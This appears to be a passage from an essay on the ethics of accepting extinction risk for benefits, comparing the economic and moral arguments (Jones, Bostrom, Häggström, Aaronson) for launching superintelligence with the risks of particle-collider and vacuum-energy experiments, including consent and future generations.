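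In his second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. The AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, and it may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the table, γ measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value, and the percentages are the highest extinction risks worth taking.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
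|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 3, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 2.6%. Jones explains that longer life would justify much more risk because lower mortality and extinction both affect people's chances of staying alive, whereas each gain in wealth is worth less than the last. An experiment that made people richer without extending their lives would therefore justify a much smaller risk, unless extra wealth loses its value unusually slowly.

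Jones also considers giving future people more weight. If the AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer. This assumes that people would never achieve the lower death rate without AI. If they could do so a century later, the gamble would benefit only the generations before then, but it would still endanger all the later ones.

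He points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, which could justify lower limits.

A selfish person can also have reason to pay for safety. Jones cites a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. At that rate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth $100,000 to that person.

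### Why selfish people would launch too early

Someone who wanted humanity to survive as long as possible would wait longer than a selfish person. Suppose the risk of a launch falls by 10% a year and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Suppose also that a successful launch would remove those dangers. For humanity's survival, the best time to launch is when the yearly fall in the risk no longer outweighs the danger of waiting:

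0.001/(0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 1%

In Bostrom's model, a person with 40 years left would launch at the same rate of progress once the risk fell to about 19%. Waiting is riskier for that person than for humanity because, in this example, the person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct.

Improving safety could therefore increase the danger. A selfish developer facing a 25% risk would wait. If someone published a technique that reduced the risk to 15%, the developer would launch immediately, although humanity's chances would be better if everyone waited until the risk fell to 1%. The technique would help only if people could also prevent an early launch. A government that expected to lose a war might act the same way, because it could fear its own destruction far more than human extinction.

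### Consent and the people left out

In surgery, the patient who takes the risk decides whether to have the operation. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who is waiting at a bridge that is starting to open and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. On the selfish threshold, saving five minutes justifies a risk of only about one in four million for someone with 40 years left. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks the passengers, while AI companies have asked almost none of the people they endanger.

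Häggström acknowledges that the medical idea of informed consent does not work well for a whole planet. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any project that affected the world. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that anything less is not informed consent, because some people would have no right to opt out. Häggström instead asks for democratic consent, through elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

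*Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom, suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree to the gamble first. Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for saying nothing about consent, an omission he considers elitist. Bostrom does note that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would usually make the best delay shorter. But an argument that a gamble would benefit people does not establish that they have agreed to it.

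Häggström also doubts that most people have the preferences the model assumes. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to override that refusal on the grounds that people don't understand their own interests. His guess, which a vote could test, is not survey evidence, and people might answer differently if they were dying or could clearly imagine a healthy life of 1,000 years.

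How to treat future people is harder to settle by voting, because they can't vote. Bostrom takes into account that people care about their relatives, but he thinks the effects may roughly cancel out, since the old want their grandchildren to be safe and the young want their grandparents to live long enough to benefit. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today, and that he also cares about later generations. His objection applies even on a person-affecting view, if fulfilling people's wishes for the future is part of what is good for them.

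Governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who will live centuries from now, which is some evidence for Bostrom's narrower focus. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any. Someone who would pay little to make people in 2500 richer might still pay a great deal to ensure that humanity survives until then.

Another critic objects that the calculation would favour people willing to kill most of humanity to extend a few lives. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, slightly better than 40. In the simple model, this is no worse than a 97% chance of killing everyone, and Bostrom notes that his *x* can stand for the expected share of the population killed. The critic adds that anyone who cared even slightly about future generations would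 prefer the certain massacre to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants. Most people would find the massacre monstrous, so they should find the gamble at least as bad.

The reply to this critic was that killing a randomly chosen part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The killing would also create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. These are good reasons to judge the two cases differently, but the life-expectancy calculation includes neither. The critic's objection is therefore a strong argument against using that calculation alone to decide what is permissible.

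Even a low personal limit on risk can be dangerous if people apply it repeatedly. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because he hoped AI would protect people from other dangers. A 2% risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths among eight billion people. If developers accepted a separate 2% risk for each new system, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 systems.

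### Risky pleasures

A selfish case for a collider has to rely on benefits smaller than a 1,400-year lifespan, because physicists do not claim that a collider will make anyone live that long. People already trade some safety for enjoyment, and Kent found it arguable that a species might do the same.

Suppose a skydive has a one in 100,000 chance of killing the jumper. Someone with 40 years left gives up about three and a half hours of life expectancy, which may be worth it for an exciting day. If all eight billion people enjoyed an experiment just as much, each of them could reasonably accept the same risk for the same reason, even though the expected number of deaths would be 80,000.

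However, if everyone took the same risk as a skydiver in a single experiment, a failure would kill them all at once. When a skydiver dies, other people are still alive to enjoy their lives and have children. The comparison is convincing only if nobody cares what happens after their own death, and if everyone agrees to the risk and shares the enjoyment, but most of the people a collider might endanger would hardly notice its results.

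### What a physicist could gain

A physicist might value the knowledge enough to accept a large risk. If an experiment doesn't change anyone's life expectancy, Bostrom's condition becomes *x* < 1 − *q*₀/*q*₁. From a physicist's own point of view, a discovery that made the rest of their life 0.1% better would then justify a risk of about 0.1%, or 8 million expected deaths. Kent thought the public would reject a risk of 2 in 100 million, the figure in the main supernova bound for RHIC, but the physicist would accept it for a benefit worth 25 extra seconds of life.

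Reputation is a weaker justification for accepting the risk than knowledge is. A prize or the credit for a discovery may matter a great deal to one physicist, but if a rival would otherwise have won it, the world gains nothing from the change of winner. Competition can still encourage people to take risks, because each laboratory counts its own success as a benefit and ignores the rival's loss, while society should count the discovery only once.

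Strumia imagined using a tiny contained bubble to extract the energy of a false vacuum. That energy would be a much larger benefit. A new source of energy could help everyone and perhaps keep people alive, so it comes closer than a collider to the promised benefits of superintelligence. But a civilisation able to try it might already have long lives and plenty of energy, so it would have more to lose and less to gain.

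The surgery comparison depends on several premises that do not hold for a collider, some of which do not hold for superintelligence either. The middle column uses the assumptions of Bostrom's model.

| Premise | Heart surgery | Superintelligence | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the procedure, people will die of something it could cure | Yes | Yes | No |
| The people at risk receive the main benefit | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
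| The people at risk have agreed | Yes | No | No |
| Other people survive if it fails | Yes | No | No |

Without some estimate of how likely a collider is to eventually lead to a cure, running one is more like performing exploratory surgery on a healthy patient who has not agreed to it.

Extracting vacuum energy would resemble the heart operation more closely if a civilisation was about to run out of energy and had no other source. Refusing could then be fatal, and everyone might share the benefit. But many stars will shine for billions of years, so a civilisation capable of the experiment would probably have safer ways to get energy. If it lost control of the bubble, the decay would spread to any inhabited worlds within reach, including those that did not need the energy.
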